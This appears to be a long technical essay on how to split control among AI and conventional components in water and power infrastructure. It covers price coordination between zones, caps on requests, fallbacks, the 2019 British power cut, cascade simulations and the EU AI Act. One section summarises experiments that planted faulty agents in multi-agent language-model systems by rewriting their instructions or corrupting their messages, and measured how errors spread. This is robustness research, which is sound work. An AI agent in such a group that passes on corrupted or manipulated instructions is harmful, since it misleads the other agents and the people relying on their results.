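The example utility has no shared signal as precise as frequency. Pressure drops when the zones overdraw their source, but too unevenly to show how much each zone should cut back. A coordinator can supply a signal in the form of a price, which can be just a number in the software, with no money changing hands.

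On the night of the shortage, the four zones want 160, 120, 100 and 60 cubic metres an hour, which is 40 more than the source can supply. Each zone measures its loss as the square of its shortfall *s*. If the price is *p*, the zone chooses the shortfall that minimises

*s*² + *p* × (wanted amount − *s*).

Increasing a shortfall of *s* by one unit adds about 2*s* to the loss and saves the price *p*, so the best shortfall is *p*/2. Each zone therefore requests its wanted amount minus half the price.

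The coordinator starts with a price of 0 and adds up the requests. It then raises the price by a quarter of the excess over 400, announces the new price and collects new requests. If the requests total less than 400, it lowers the price in the same way. The pumps follow the result only once the excess is negligible.

| Round | Price | Cut in each zone (m³/h) | Total requested (m³/h) | Excess (m³/h) |
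|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 440 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 420 | 20 |
| 3 | 15 | 7.5 | 410 | 10 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 8.75 | 405 | 5 |
| Limit | 20 | 10 | 400 | 0 |

The excess halves in every round and is below 1 cubic metre an hour by the seventh. As the price approaches 20, the cut in each zone approaches 10, which is the division a central controller would choose. The results match because a common price makes one more unit of shortfall equally harmful in every zone, so moving water between zones cannot reduce the total loss.

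The coordinator does not need to know why a zone wants water. If zone 4 contains a hospital and counts its losses ten times as heavily, it gives up an amount of water equal to only a twentieth of the price, and the price settles at about 25.8. Zone 4 loses 1.3 cubic metres an hour and the others lose 12.9 each. But the coordinator cannot tell whether a zone is exaggerating its need. If the zones belonged to different companies, charging them the price in real money would discourage this.

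The size of the price change also matters. If the coordinator adjusted the price by the whole excess instead of a quarter of it, the price would keep alternating between 0 and 40. Delays make such swings more likely. Adjusting by half the excess brings the price to 20 in one step when the requests are current, but if the requests are always one round old, the price cycles through 0, 20, 40, 40, 20 and 0. Adjusting by a quarter of the excess with the same delay makes the price overshoot to 25 and then settle.

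### How a false request spreads

Suppose a faulty scheduler in zone 1 requests 300 cubic metres an hour instead of 160. Total requests now exceed the supply by 180, so the price rises to 90 and every zone reduces its request by 45. Zone 1 still receives far more than it needs, while zone 4 receives only 15.

| Zone 1's stated want (m³/h) | Zone 1 receives | Zone 2 receives | Zone 3 receives | Zone 4 receives | Total loss |
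|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 (correct) | 150 | 110 | 90 | 50 | 400 |
| 300 (false) | 255 | 75 | 55 | 15 | 6,075 |
| 300, capped at 180 | 165 | 105 | 85 | 45 | 675 |

The loss of 6,075 is worse than the 4,000 under fixed quotas, where zone 1 would have received 100 regardless of its request. The price calculation would not reveal the fault, because a false request for 300 looks the same as a real one.

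Capping how much each zone can request prevents most of the damage. With zone 1 capped at 180, the excess is 60, every zone gives up 15, and the loss is 675. Setting the cap requires only a rough estimate of the zone's normal demand, and a separate program can apply it, much as a runtime monitor checks pump commands.

However, a cap blocks genuine but unusual requests. If firefighting really raised zone 1's demand to 240, the zone would receive only 165 under the cap and the total loss would be 6,300. Without the cap, every zone would give up 30 and the loss would be 3,600. Staff therefore need a quick way to raise the cap after confirming the demand.

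The coordinator can also fail. If its price stuck at 200, every local controller would try to cut its zone's supply by 100 cubic metres an hour, zones 3 and 4 would receive nothing, and the loss would be 33,600. If each local controller capped the price at 50, no zone's supply would be cut by more than 25 and the loss would be 2,500. The coordinator could still resolve a shortage of up to 100 cubic metres an hour under this cap.

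### When the coordinator goes silent

When a local controller stops receiving messages from the coordinator, it cannot distinguish a coordinator crash from a broken link, so its response has to be safe in both cases.

Continuing with the last price is risky. If the price stays at 20 and each zone's demand rises by 10, the zones will draw 440 cubic metres an hour from a source that yields 400. Continuing with the last agreed amounts of 150, 110, 90 and 50 is safer, because the total stays at 400 even if demand changes. But this division becomes less suitable as conditions change, so the zones should eventually switch to fixed quotas of 100 each.

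The controllers have to switch to their quotas together. Suppose zones 3 and 4 lose contact and switch while zones 1 and 2 continue as before. Zone 3 takes 100 and zone 4 takes its full demand of 60, so the total rises to 420.

The utility can prevent this by making every agreed amount expire at a set time, such as the next quarter-hour, unless the coordinator renews it. If the coordinator crashes, all four zones switch to their quotas at the same time. If it loses contact with only zones 3 and 4, it reserves 200 cubic metres an hour for them before their amounts expire and divides the other 200 between zones 1 and 2. Some of the reserved water goes unused, but the zones never overdraw the source.

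All these rules assume that the source still yields 400. If it might yield less, each zone also needs a local rule that slows its pumps when the pressure at its intake falls. Like the automatic response on a power grid, this rule would work without messages, but it would not divide the water fairly.

When the coordinator returns, the zones should keep their quotas until the new requests fit within the supply. If they followed its first price of 0 immediately, they would draw 440.

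### Accidents in which no part fails

Caps and expiry times protect against parts that break. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that many accidents in complex systems happen even though every part works as specified. Dividing a system into small, well-tested components does not prevent these accidents, because they result from how the components interact.

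Her main example is a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all settings unchanged if any fault occurred. The computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. As programmed, it kept the water flow low. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

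More reliable parts would not have prevented this. Leveson recommends identifying limits on the behaviour of the whole system and designing controls to enforce them. For the reactor, the limit would be that the water valve must always open before the catalyst valve. A monitor on the combined flow from the example utility's source would enforce such a limit.

Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* repeated the argument in 2026 with a more recent case, the 2014 explosion of a reactor during a restart at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. An automatic system had closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns waste gas. This also trapped the gas building up in the reactor. The protective devices worked as designed until the pressure destroyed the reactor. Leveson expects AI in process control to worsen such problems, particularly for the people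 who supervise it, but offers no data on AI.

Price coordination could produce an accident of this kind if the schedulers learn from experience. After one night of shortage, each learns that it receives 10 less than it requests, so the next night it adds 10 to its request. The requests now total 480, each zone's request is cut by 20, and each receives the same amount as before. On the third night, each adds 20. The price rises every night although supply and actual need have not changed. If zone 4 has a simpler scheduler that never inflates its request, it receives 42.5 on the second night instead of 50, and less on each night after that. Someone testing any one scheduler would probably conclude that it had made a sensible adjustment.

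Leveson promotes a method called STPA for finding such problems in advance. Analysts list the losses to prevent, map which controller commands what, identify commands that would be dangerous in some situation, and work out how each could arise. She cites a comparison at a fertiliser plant, where a conventional expert review produced 436 recommendations but missed a valve problem that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. This is a single case, and Leveson helped develop STPA.

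Her objection is not an argument for central control, though. Merging the four schedulers into one program would move their interactions inside it, where they might be harder to observe. Boundaries between controllers help if someone has also designed the interactions across them. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) attributes the safety of air traffic control partly to its division into sectors with carefully limited handovers.

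### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any arrangement could be right for the most dangerous systems. His theory, developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, rests on two properties. The first is complexity, which lets small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the second is tight coupling, which means that effects spread quickly with little slack to absorb them.

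Perrow argues in *Accidents, Normal* that complexity and tight coupling require different kinds of control. Complexity requires local discretion, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures. Tight coupling requires central command, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system. He thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for a system to be centralised and decentralised at once.

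Layered grid control avoids part of this dilemma by planning responses centrally and carrying them out locally. Engineers decide in advance how every power station should respond to a fall in frequency, and each station then responds on its own, because waiting for a central command would take too long. Leveson describes this kind of delegation as a common way to deal with delays. But it works only for events that the engineers anticipated, so Perrow's concern about unforeseen combinations of failures remains.

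Dulac and colleagues consider Perrow too pessimistic because he treats redundancy as the only engineering remedy and overlooks simpler, less tightly coupled designs. Yet Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, recommended a similar design that splits complex systems into units connected by monitored links, even though this is less efficient. A utility with local controllers, a coordinator and caps on requests is close to that design.

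Another partial solution comes from aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing without permission. Dulac and colleagues point out that this authority works in only one direction. The example utility could similarly let each zone take less water than its agreed amount but never more. However, an action that is cautious for one part can harm the whole system, as happened with British trains in 2019.

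### The British power cut of 9 August 2019

At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protective equipment cleared the fault within a tenth of a second, but more than a million customers lost power soon afterwards. The equipment involved was conventional. The sequence of events below comes from Ofgem.

| Time after the strike | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Almost at once | Small generators on local networks disconnect | About 150 MW |
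| Within about 1 second | The Hornsea offshore wind farm cuts its output | 737 MW |
| Within about 1 second | A steam turbine at the Little Barford power station disconnects | 244 MW |
| Soon afterwards | More small generators disconnect because the frequency is falling quickly | 350–430 MW |
| 25 seconds | Automatic reserves stop the fall at 49.1 hertz | |
| About 1 minute | A gas turbine at Little Barford shuts down | 210 MW |
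| Next few seconds | The frequency falls below 49 hertz; more small generators disconnect and 29 trains shut down | About 200 MW of generation |
| Next few seconds | The frequency falls below 48.8 hertz and local networks disconnect customers | 892 MW of demand |
| About 1.5 minutes | Staff shut down the second gas turbine at Little Barford | 187 MW |
| 5 minutes | The frequency is back at 50 hertz | |
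| 45 minutes | All customers have power again | |

The system operator had enough automatic reserve for a loss of 1,000 megawatts, but the grid had lost about 1,500 before the first gas turbine shut down. Small generators contributed substantially to the loss. Many had protection meant to disconnect them if their part of the network became separated from the main grid. This protection had to detect a separation indirectly, from signs such as a rapid change in frequency, whereas the devices at the French border during the Iberian blackout did not need to identify a cause. On 9 August the protection was triggered wrongly and disconnected generators that were still connected to the main grid, which needed their power.

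Disconnecting customers was also less effective than it should have been. Local networks cut 892 megawatts of demand, but the net benefit to the transmission grid was only about 350 megawatts. Ofgem inferred that roughly 550 megawatts of small generation had been lost at the same time, and wanted an explanation.

The trains caused the most visible disruption. They shut down because of their own software; Bialek (2019) notes that the disconnections did not cut off the track's power supply. According to the Office of Rail and Road's *Railway power disruption report* (2020), the standard allows the supply frequency to fall to 47 hertz, but an advisory note requires trains to operate normally only between 49 and 51 hertz. Outside that range they may disconnect, and all 29 did so within 200 milliseconds of the frequency falling below 49 hertz.

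Drivers could restart some of the trains, but 22 remained locked until a technician reset them. They blocked the lines into two major London stations, King's Cross and St Pancras. The Register (2020) reports that the disruption cancelled 371 trains, partly cancelled 220 and delayed 873. It also quotes the rail regulator's conclusion that the trains' collective response followed the software design but "was not an explicit intention". Siemens, the manufacturer, accepted that a brief drop in frequency should not cause a permanent lock-out.

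This fits Leveson's argument well. Each train shut down to protect its own equipment, and the grid recovered within five minutes, but the trains could not recover with it. Checking one train against the standard would not have revealed the problem, because the standard allowed the shutdown. Finding it required asking what would happen if every train of the same type stopped at once and needed a technician.

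The power cut itself fits less well, because some parts did fail. The wind farm's voltage control became unstable, and conflicting readings from speed sensors shut down the steam turbine. Rules required both plants to stay connected after such a fault. Even so, *Publication of final technical report*, by the system operator National Grid ESO, stated that the electricity system had "operated as it should". That is true of the final layer of protection, which prevented a wider blackout, but Ofgem considered many of the small generators' disconnections unnecessary.

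The first losses happened in about a second, too quickly for a coordinator to prevent them by sending messages. It could have helped years earlier by making sure that the settings of generators, trains and emergency switches worked together. Ofgem thought the system operator could have been more proactive about small generators, whose output neither it nor the local networks could monitor in real time.

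The recovery also showed why some local decisions need permission. Two local network operators reconnected customers before the system operator told them to, which Ofgem said could have endangered the recovery. They could see that their own customers had no power, but only the system operator knew whether the grid had enough generation to supply them.

### Experiments with groups of language-model agents

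Some companies now divide office and software work among several AI agents that exchange messages in ordinary language. Researchers have tested how errors spread in such groups, and these tests provide the most direct evidence so far on coordination among AI components.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reported an early experiment with deliberately planted errors in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They gave programming, mathematics, translation and text-judging tasks to six multi-agent systems built on the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In each test, they made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages.

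Average performance fell by 23.7% when agents passed their work down a line, 10.5% when they talked as equals, and 5.5% when one agent supervised the others. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in supervised groups to the supervisor comparing several answers to the same question. Letting agents challenge each other and adding an inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the more vulnerable systems.

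These results give little evidence about faulty coordinators, because the planted fault was never in the agent that gave the final answer. In one supervised system, for example, the faulty agent was a debater and never the judge. The results also cover only two systems of each type, and these systems differed in more than their structure.

A larger study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compared arrangements without planting faults. It tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, programming and planning in the game Minecraft. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same overall computing budget.

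Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Decentralised agents debated each other. In the centralised arrangement, one agent assigned the work and checked the results. The hybrid arrangement kept this central agent but also let the other agents message each other directly.

| Arrangement | Error factor from work records | Tasks solved | Reasoning turns per task | Coordination errors |
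|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 7.2 | Not applicable |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 11.4 | 0% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 26.1 | 3.2% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 44.3 | 12.4% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 27.7 | 1.8% |

The factor of 17.2 is an estimate, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. They failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% failure rate of single agents. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the arrangements, the error factor no longer had a statistically significant effect on performance.

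The best arrangement depended heavily on the task. Central coordination improved financial analysis by 80.8% compared with a single agent, because agents could study filings, news and operations separately. In Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before, every group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Larger groups also took more turns, and the study's formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7 for one. In the utility's price scheme, each additional zone adds only one request per round.

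Neither experiment involved physical equipment, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks lacked real-world feedback loops. An agent that empties a tank by mistake cannot undo the error the way it can correct a wrong paragraph before anyone uses it. The checking agents could also compare several answers to one question. A utility's coordinator cannot do this because it receives a different demand from each of four zones, and knowing zone 2's demand is little help in judging whether zone 1 really needs 300 cubic metres an hour.

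The independent agents are also a poor model of isolated zones, because they all worked on one task and their errors ended up in one combined answer. If a pump scheduler in an isolated zone fails, its error stays in that zone.

The example utility could get more relevant evidence by introducing faults into a simulation of its own network. It could make zone 1 request 300 cubic metres an hour, freeze the price, and cut off two zones during a shortage, then measure how low each tank falls. Running the same faults with fixed quotas would show whether coordination still performs better when parts of it fail.

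## Choosing how large a component should be

An operator choosing the size of a component has to weigh the damage from one failure against the harm from lost coordination. Two simulation studies of cascading failures compared the two, and both found the lowest risk somewhere between full isolation and full connection. Neither study involved AI, but the same trade-off arises when an operator decides how many zones one AI component should control.

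### Links that absorb overloads and links that import them

In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (*PNAS*, 2012), Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht asked whether a network benefits from connecting to another network. They used the sandpile model, a standard simplified model of cascades. Grains, which represent load, fall on random points of a network. When a point holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain along each link, which may make neighbouring points topple too. Each moving grain has a small chance of disappearing, so the load does not build up forever.

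Their main simulation had two networks of 2,000 points each. Each point had three links within its own network and, with probability *p*, one more to the other network. They dropped two million grains and counted the cascades that toppled more than half of one network.

These large cascades became about 70% rarer as *p* rose from almost zero to 0.075 (about 150 links between the networks), then more common again as *p* rose further. A few links help because they carry load to the neighbouring network, which usually absorbs it. With many links, the load returns more often, and the neighbour's own large cascades spread in more easily.

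Connecting the networks also made the largest cascades in the combined system bigger. In the model, each new link raises the capacity of the points it joins, so the whole system holds more load. When Brummitt and colleagues redirected existing links instead of adding new ones, the largest combined cascades did not grow significantly, so the extra load caused most of the increase. This suggests that real operators would be safest keeping a new connection in reserve, and that using it to run everything closer to its limits could cancel the benefit.

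No single number of links between the networks suited every purpose. Small cascades were rarest with no such links. When one network had three internal links per point and the other had four, the weaker network did best at a *p* of about 0.05 and the stronger at about 0.3. Their owners would therefore disagree about how many links to build between them.

The model's main weakness is that sand moves only to neighbouring points, while failures in real outage records can make long jumps. Brummitt and D'Souza later co-wrote *Transdisciplinary electric power grid science* (Brummitt, Hines and colleagues, 2013), which warns that naive models based only on a grid's layout "offer little insight". *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* analysed 19 years of North American blackouts and also questioned whether the sandpile model describes them. The benefit of links may also depend on the shape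 of the networks. *Cascading failures in scale-free interdependent networks* found that three structural features, including links between the two networks' hubs, were all necessary to shrink large sandpile cascades significantly.

*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* used a more physical model and found no optimum at an intermediate number of links. It connected a simulated Polish power grid to a communication network and varied the share of points with a link. More links always helped if power equipment kept running after losing its link, because a control centre could relieve overloaded lines, but they always did harm if the equipment stopped as soon as its link failed. These links carried control signals instead of load, so the result does not refute the sandpile study. But it shows that the best design can depend on whether equipment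 can run without its link, which the operator controls.

### How large a power grid should be

*Does size matter?* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2014) uses a model that is closer to a real grid. Lines fail at random, power redistributes according to linear equations, and software adjusts generation to avoid disconnecting customers. Any line still overloaded then fails with a fixed probability. Demand grows by about 1.8% a year, and the model strengthens lines after they are involved in a blackout.

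Researchers compared single grids of up to 1,600 points with groups of separate 100-point grids of the same total size. The separate grids had more blackouts because they could not help each other when demand fluctuated. The average blackout cut off about the same share of demand in both cases, but very large blackouts were much more likely in the single grid.

To decide which arrangement was better, Carreras and colleagues estimated the cost of a blackout by multiplying the power lost by the duration. They had no data on duration, so they assumed that it grows in proportion to the power lost, which makes the cost grow with the square of the blackout's size. They then looked for the size at which a single grid had the lowest risk relative to separate grids of the same total size.

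| Probability that an overloaded line fails | Best grid size (points) |
|---|---|
| 7.5% | 230 |
| 3.7% | 332 |
| 2.8% | 449 |
| 1.8% | 656 |
| 0.9% | 1,895 |

The best grid size increases as the lines become more reliable. The figure of 1,895 is an extrapolation, because the largest simulated grid had 1,600 points.

AIP Publishing's *Is the Power Grid too Big?* (2014) quotes Newman as saying that the best size for a grid is 500 to 700 points, while the grid of the western United States has more than 16,000. According to the table, that range applies only if overloaded lines fail roughly 2% of the time, a probability that is hard to estimate. The simulated grids were also artificial and uniform. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that larger grids are always better, but it is weak support for dividing the western grid into 25 pieces of that size.

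The squared cost is open to challenge. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, note that even a short blackout can be very expensive for a factory, so costs may rise less than proportionally with duration, at least up to a point. They also attribute very large blackouts to very large cities, whereas Carreras and colleagues attribute them to grids operating close to a critical point. If Nesti and colleagues are right, upgrading the network would make large blackouts only modestly less likely, and local generation and storage might be a better investment.

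Carreras and colleagues compared only complete connection with complete separation, but they suggested that weakly connected regions might combine the advantages of both. Regions can be weakly connected through tree partitioning or direct-current links. In *Reducing blackout risk by segmenting European power grid with HVDC lines*, Gomila, Carreras and colleagues (2025) simulated direct-current links that adjust their flow during a cascade to keep as many customers connected as possible. Total blackout risk fell by about 30% when these links separated Spain and Portugal from the rest of Europe, and by slightly more when they divided the continent in half, which required far more links.

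Grid operators have some practical experience with this approach. *Contingency Identification of Cascading Failures in Power Transmission Networks* (2019) reports that Québec escaped the 2003 blackout because direct-current links connected it to the American grid. *Addressing intra-area oscillations and frequency stability after DC segmentation* (2024) notes that China first divided a grid in this way in 2016, to prevent overloads on lines between regions.

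However, the type of model used in both grid studies leaves out reactive power and cannot show generators falling out of step, two factors that mattered in the Iberian blackout. *The effect of HVDC lines in power-grids via Kuramoto modelling* (Benedek and Ódor, 2025) simulated generators falling out of step on a map of the European grid, using random values for supply and demand. Replacing 36 Baltic seabed cables with direct-current links made cascades smaller under many conditions but increased the differences in frequency across the grid, so dividing a grid may reduce one danger while increasing another.

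### One, two or four controllers

The example utility can make the same kind of comparison with simpler arithmetic. Suppose it could run its four zones with one controller, two controllers that each run two zones, or four controllers. Each controller fails 0.1 times a year. A failure that affects *z* zones causes harm of 100 × *z*², because staff can help one zone by hand but not four at once. Lost coordination costs nothing with one controller, 30 a year with two, and 90 a year with four. These numbers are invented, and the unit could be thousands of dollars.

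| Controllers | Failures a year | Harm per failure | Expected harm a year | Lost coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1,600 | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 400 | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 90 | 130 |

Two controllers are best. Going from one to two prevents 80 units of harm and adds 30 through lost coordination, while going from two to four prevents only another 40 and adds another 60. The middle option is not always best. If lost coordination added only 20 units with two controllers and 40 with four, total harm would be 160 units with one controller, 100 with two and 80 with four, and the utility should choose four.

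More reliable controllers justify larger territories, as more reliable lines justified larger grids in the study by Carreras and colleagues. One controller would be best if each failed less often than about once in 27 years, and four would be best if each failed more often than about once in seven years. A good fallback has the same effect as greater reliability, so investing in fallbacks can make central control safe enough to be worthwhile. If a fallback prevented three-quarters of the harm from every failure, the totals would be 40, 50 and 100, and the utility should choose one controller.

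Now suppose that half of all failures affect every controller at once (a beta factor of 50%). These shared failures happen 0.05 times a year and cause 80 units of expected harm however many controllers there are. Splitting reduces only the harm from the other half of failures.

| Controllers | Harm from shared failures | Harm from separate failures | Lost coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
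| 1 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 160 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 30 | 150 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 190 |

Two controllers are still best, but their advantage over one has shrunk from 50 to 10, and four are now the worst choice. If more than 62.5% of failures were shared, one controller would be best. A utility in this position might gain more by making its two controllers less alike than by adding more. This simple calculation can also understate the danger from shared failures. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (2019) reports a simulation of the Polish grid in which the risk of cascades rose more than proportionally as the initial outages became more correlated.

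The result depends most on how harm grows with the number of zones affected. If each affected zone adds 100, the expected harm is 40 a year with one, two or four controllers, and lost coordination brings the totals to 40, 70 and 130. Using four controllers instead of one then only replaces a failure of all four zones every ten years with a failure of one zone every two and a half years. If the utility would still pay to avoid the large failure, losing four zones at once must be more than four times as bad as losing one, so harm is not proportional to the number of zones.

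Splitting one controller into several can increase expected harm. Suppose each controller fails once every ten years on average, and any failure, however small, forces the utility to warn the whole city not to drink the water, which does 400 units of harm. One controller then causes 40 units of expected harm a year, two cause 80, and four cause 160.

Before it compares designs, the utility should therefore estimate how harm grows as more zones fail. It could ask how many zones its staff can run by hand, how many it can supply with water tankers, and how long repairs would take if all the zones failed together. Harm probably rises steeply when one of these resources runs out.

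### Five questions for a real decision

Few operators have reliable figures for failure rates or lost coordination. They can still narrow the choice by asking five questions about each task.

An action has to be controlled locally if there isn't time to send data to a central controller and receive a command before the deadline. The slowest likely delay matters more than the average. A link that normally takes 2 seconds but sometimes takes 20 is too slow for an action that must happen within 10.

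If an action is hard to reverse, the component should either only advise or have to pass an independent check before it acts. An operator can correct a wrong pump speed within minutes, but nobody can easily remove a chemical overdose from water that has already left the plant.

Designers have to consider how far a component's effects reach, including its effects on shared water sources, power lines and staff, as well as on the equipment it controls. If the effects cross a zone's border, something has to monitor the combined result.

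An operator should list the model, training data, cloud services, suppliers and updates that a component shares with other components. If every controller shares an item, the operator should count any failure that item could cause as a failure of all the zones in the calculation.

The operator should name a fallback that will take over if the AI component stops, measure how long it takes to start, and work out how long it can keep running. If there is no adequate fallback, the component should not control the equipment.

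The answers on speed and reversibility may rule out some designs before any calculation. The other three answers provide the calculation's main inputs: the number of zones affected, the share of common failures and the harm per failure. The table applies the questions to three tasks.

| | Demand forecasting | Pump or generator scheduling | Emergency disconnection on a power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
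| Time available | Minutes to hours | Minutes to an hour | Often less than a second |
| Can it be undone? | Yes, until someone acts on it | Partly, but tanks and large power stations may need hours to recover | Customers lose power at once, and reconnection takes longer |
| Reach | Every scheduler that uses the forecast | The zone and any shared source or lines | Both sides of the cut |
| Likely shared parts | Weather data, model | Forecasts, price feed, supplier | As few as possible |
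| Fallback | Demand at the same hour last week | Fixed timetable with level switches | Protective devices with fixed settings |
| Suitable arrangement | One component for all zones | One for each zone or small group, with a coordinator | Separate conventional devices at each border |

Forecasting is the easiest of these tasks to centralise. One model can learn from the data of all four zones, and a forecast does no harm until a scheduler uses it. But a single error can then affect every zone. If the model forecasts 300 cubic metres an hour in each zone when the true demand is 400, all four tanks may end the hour 100 cubic metres lower than planned. Each zone could compare the forecast with demand at the same hour last week and ask an operator to confirm any difference of more than a fifth. That would catch this error, though it would also cause some unnecessary checks in a heatwave.

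The best size for a scheduling component depends on what it calculates. A pump scheduler can run one or two zones while a coordinator limits the total flow from the source. On a power grid, the limits should also cover the amount of power moving between zones. *Changes in Cascading Failure Risk with Generator Dispatch Method* (Rezaei and Hines, 2013) found in simulations that the cheapest generation plans can send more power over long distances and so increase the risk of cascades. The paper did not study AI, but an AI scheduler trained only to reduce costs could produce similar plans.

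Emergency disconnection on a power grid happens too fast for a central decision, so AI can at most help to choose the settings of the local devices in advance. The operator must also plan how to reconnect the grid. Ember's *New lines of defence* reports that the first line between France and Spain was live again ten minutes after the Iberian collapse, and that links to neighbours were essential for restarting the grid. Devices that separate two areas should therefore leave the lines between them ready for use.

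The same task can need a different arrangement in another system. If a sensor detects contamination in a water network, the operator may have to isolate a zone. Water moving at half a metre a second travels 300 metres in ten minutes, so a person may have time to confirm the alarm before closing a valve. In that case, a central AI component could reasonably monitor all the sensors and recommend which valves to close.

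### Testing a boundary with deliberate failures

An operator can test a boundary by making a component fail on purpose and checking whether anything on the other side changes. Before each test, staff should write down what they expect to happen. Otherwise they may accept an unexpected result as normal.

Testing should start with simulation because it can cover many cases safely. Suppose the example utility has four schedulers, four local controllers, four runtime monitors, a coordinator and a flow meter at the source. Each of these 14 components can give a wrong output, give no output, respond late or drift slowly. That makes 56 single failures, 1,456 combinations of failures in two components, and 23,296 in three. If each simulation takes a second, the utility can run all the triple failures in about six and a half hours. It should repeat them with low tanks and high demand, when there is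 little spare capacity to mask a problem.

A national grid has too many possible combinations of outages to test them all. A model of the Polish grid with 2,886 lines and transformers has about 4.2 million pairs and 4 billion triples. *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry* (2014) therefore searches this model for small sets of outages that cause large blackouts. It also reports a change to the system that reduced the total simulated risk by 33%. Operators can use such a search to decide which boundaries to strengthen first.

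On-site tests check what engineers only assume in a simulation, such as whether a valve still moves or a backup battery still holds its charge. The utility could begin by disconnecting one scheduler on a day of average demand, with the tank at 3,000 cubic metres and a crew beside the pumps. If the fallback did not start, the tank would lose 400 cubic metres an hour and reach the emergency reserve in five hours. The crew could agree to end the test at 2,000 cubic metres, which would leave a margin of two and a half hours.

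In later tests, staff could send the scheduler old readings, feed the local controller a plausible but wrong schedule, and disconnect the coordinator from two zones. The utility should disconnect a service that all four zones share only after these tests succeed. Staff should also watch equipment that the test isn't supposed to affect. If a screen in zone 3 freezes when they disconnect zone 1, they have found a shared part that was missing from the diagram. Each test should continue until the component is back in control, because reconnection can also cause failures.

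Like trials of new software versions, these tests can easily miss rare failures. They also tend to take place in good weather, with extra staff who know the test is coming. A result applies only to the system as it was that day, so the utility has to repeat the relevant tests after every major update or new connection.

Simulations also miss any type of failure that their designers left out. Brummitt, Hines and colleagues note that blackouts happen through overloads, faulty protective devices, voltage collapse and human error, among other mechanisms, and that even the best grid models cover only some of these. A test that simulated only overloaded lines would not have revealed the rising voltage that blacked out Spain and Portugal.

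Dividing responsibility for a network also makes shared weaknesses harder to find. Hundreds of organisations operate parts of the three American grids, and Brummitt, Hines and colleagues point out that none of them knows the state of a whole grid. Each could test its own boundaries successfully without discovering that two neighbours rely on the same line as their backup. To discover this, the organisations would need to run a joint exercise or at least exchange fallback plans.

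## What laws and official guidance ask for

An operator that puts all its zones under one AI component keeps the savings, but customers, neighbouring networks and other services bear much of the harm when the component fails. The operator may therefore choose a wider scope than is best for everyone. Laws and reliability rules can correct this by making operators pay for the damage or by limiting the scope directly.

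### Why operators may integrate too much

The example utility compared one, two and four controllers and found that two had the lowest total of expected harm and lost coordination. That total included harm to everyone affected. The utility pays the whole cost of lost coordination, mostly through higher electricity bills, but may pay for only part of the harm from failures.

| Controllers | Total cost to everyone | Cost to the utility if it bears half the harm | Cost to the utility if it bears a quarter |
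|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 80 | 40 |
| 2 | 110 | 70 | 50 |
| 4 | 130 | 110 | 100 |

If the utility bears a quarter of the harm, one controller is its cheapest option, but the total cost to everyone is 50 units a year higher than with two controllers.

Operators can reply that they already face lawsuits, reliability rules and public anger. These pressures can be effective without making operators bear all the harm. In this example, the utility prefers two controllers to one once it bears more than 37.5% of the harm.

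How much operators pay after a failure varies widely. After the British power cut of 2019, Ofgem announced that the owners of the wind farm and the power station that had failed would each pay £4.5 million. In Texas, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the grid operator ERCOT is immune from lawsuits, which blocked claims against it over the 2021 blackouts. Liability also depends on establishing the cause, and the cause of the Wuhan robotaxi stoppage is still not public.

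Public anger can also push an operator too far in the other direction, toward dividing control among too many controllers. If the utility's managers would lose their jobs over one spectacular failure, they may give its harm too much weight. Once they count the harm at more than 1.5 times its real value, they prefer four controllers, and customers lose the benefits of coordination.

### Which AI components the EU AI Act covers

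The EU AI Act has the most detailed binding rules on AI in infrastructure. It places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Point 2 of Annex III classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. This list omits railways and air traffic, so it would not cover a dispatching tool like Germany's ADA-PMB. The Act leaves AI in trains and aircraft mostly to separate product laws.

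SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a component can count as a safety component either because its purpose is to prevent or reduce a danger to people or property, or because its failure would create such a danger. The second condition can include software that has no obvious connection with safety.

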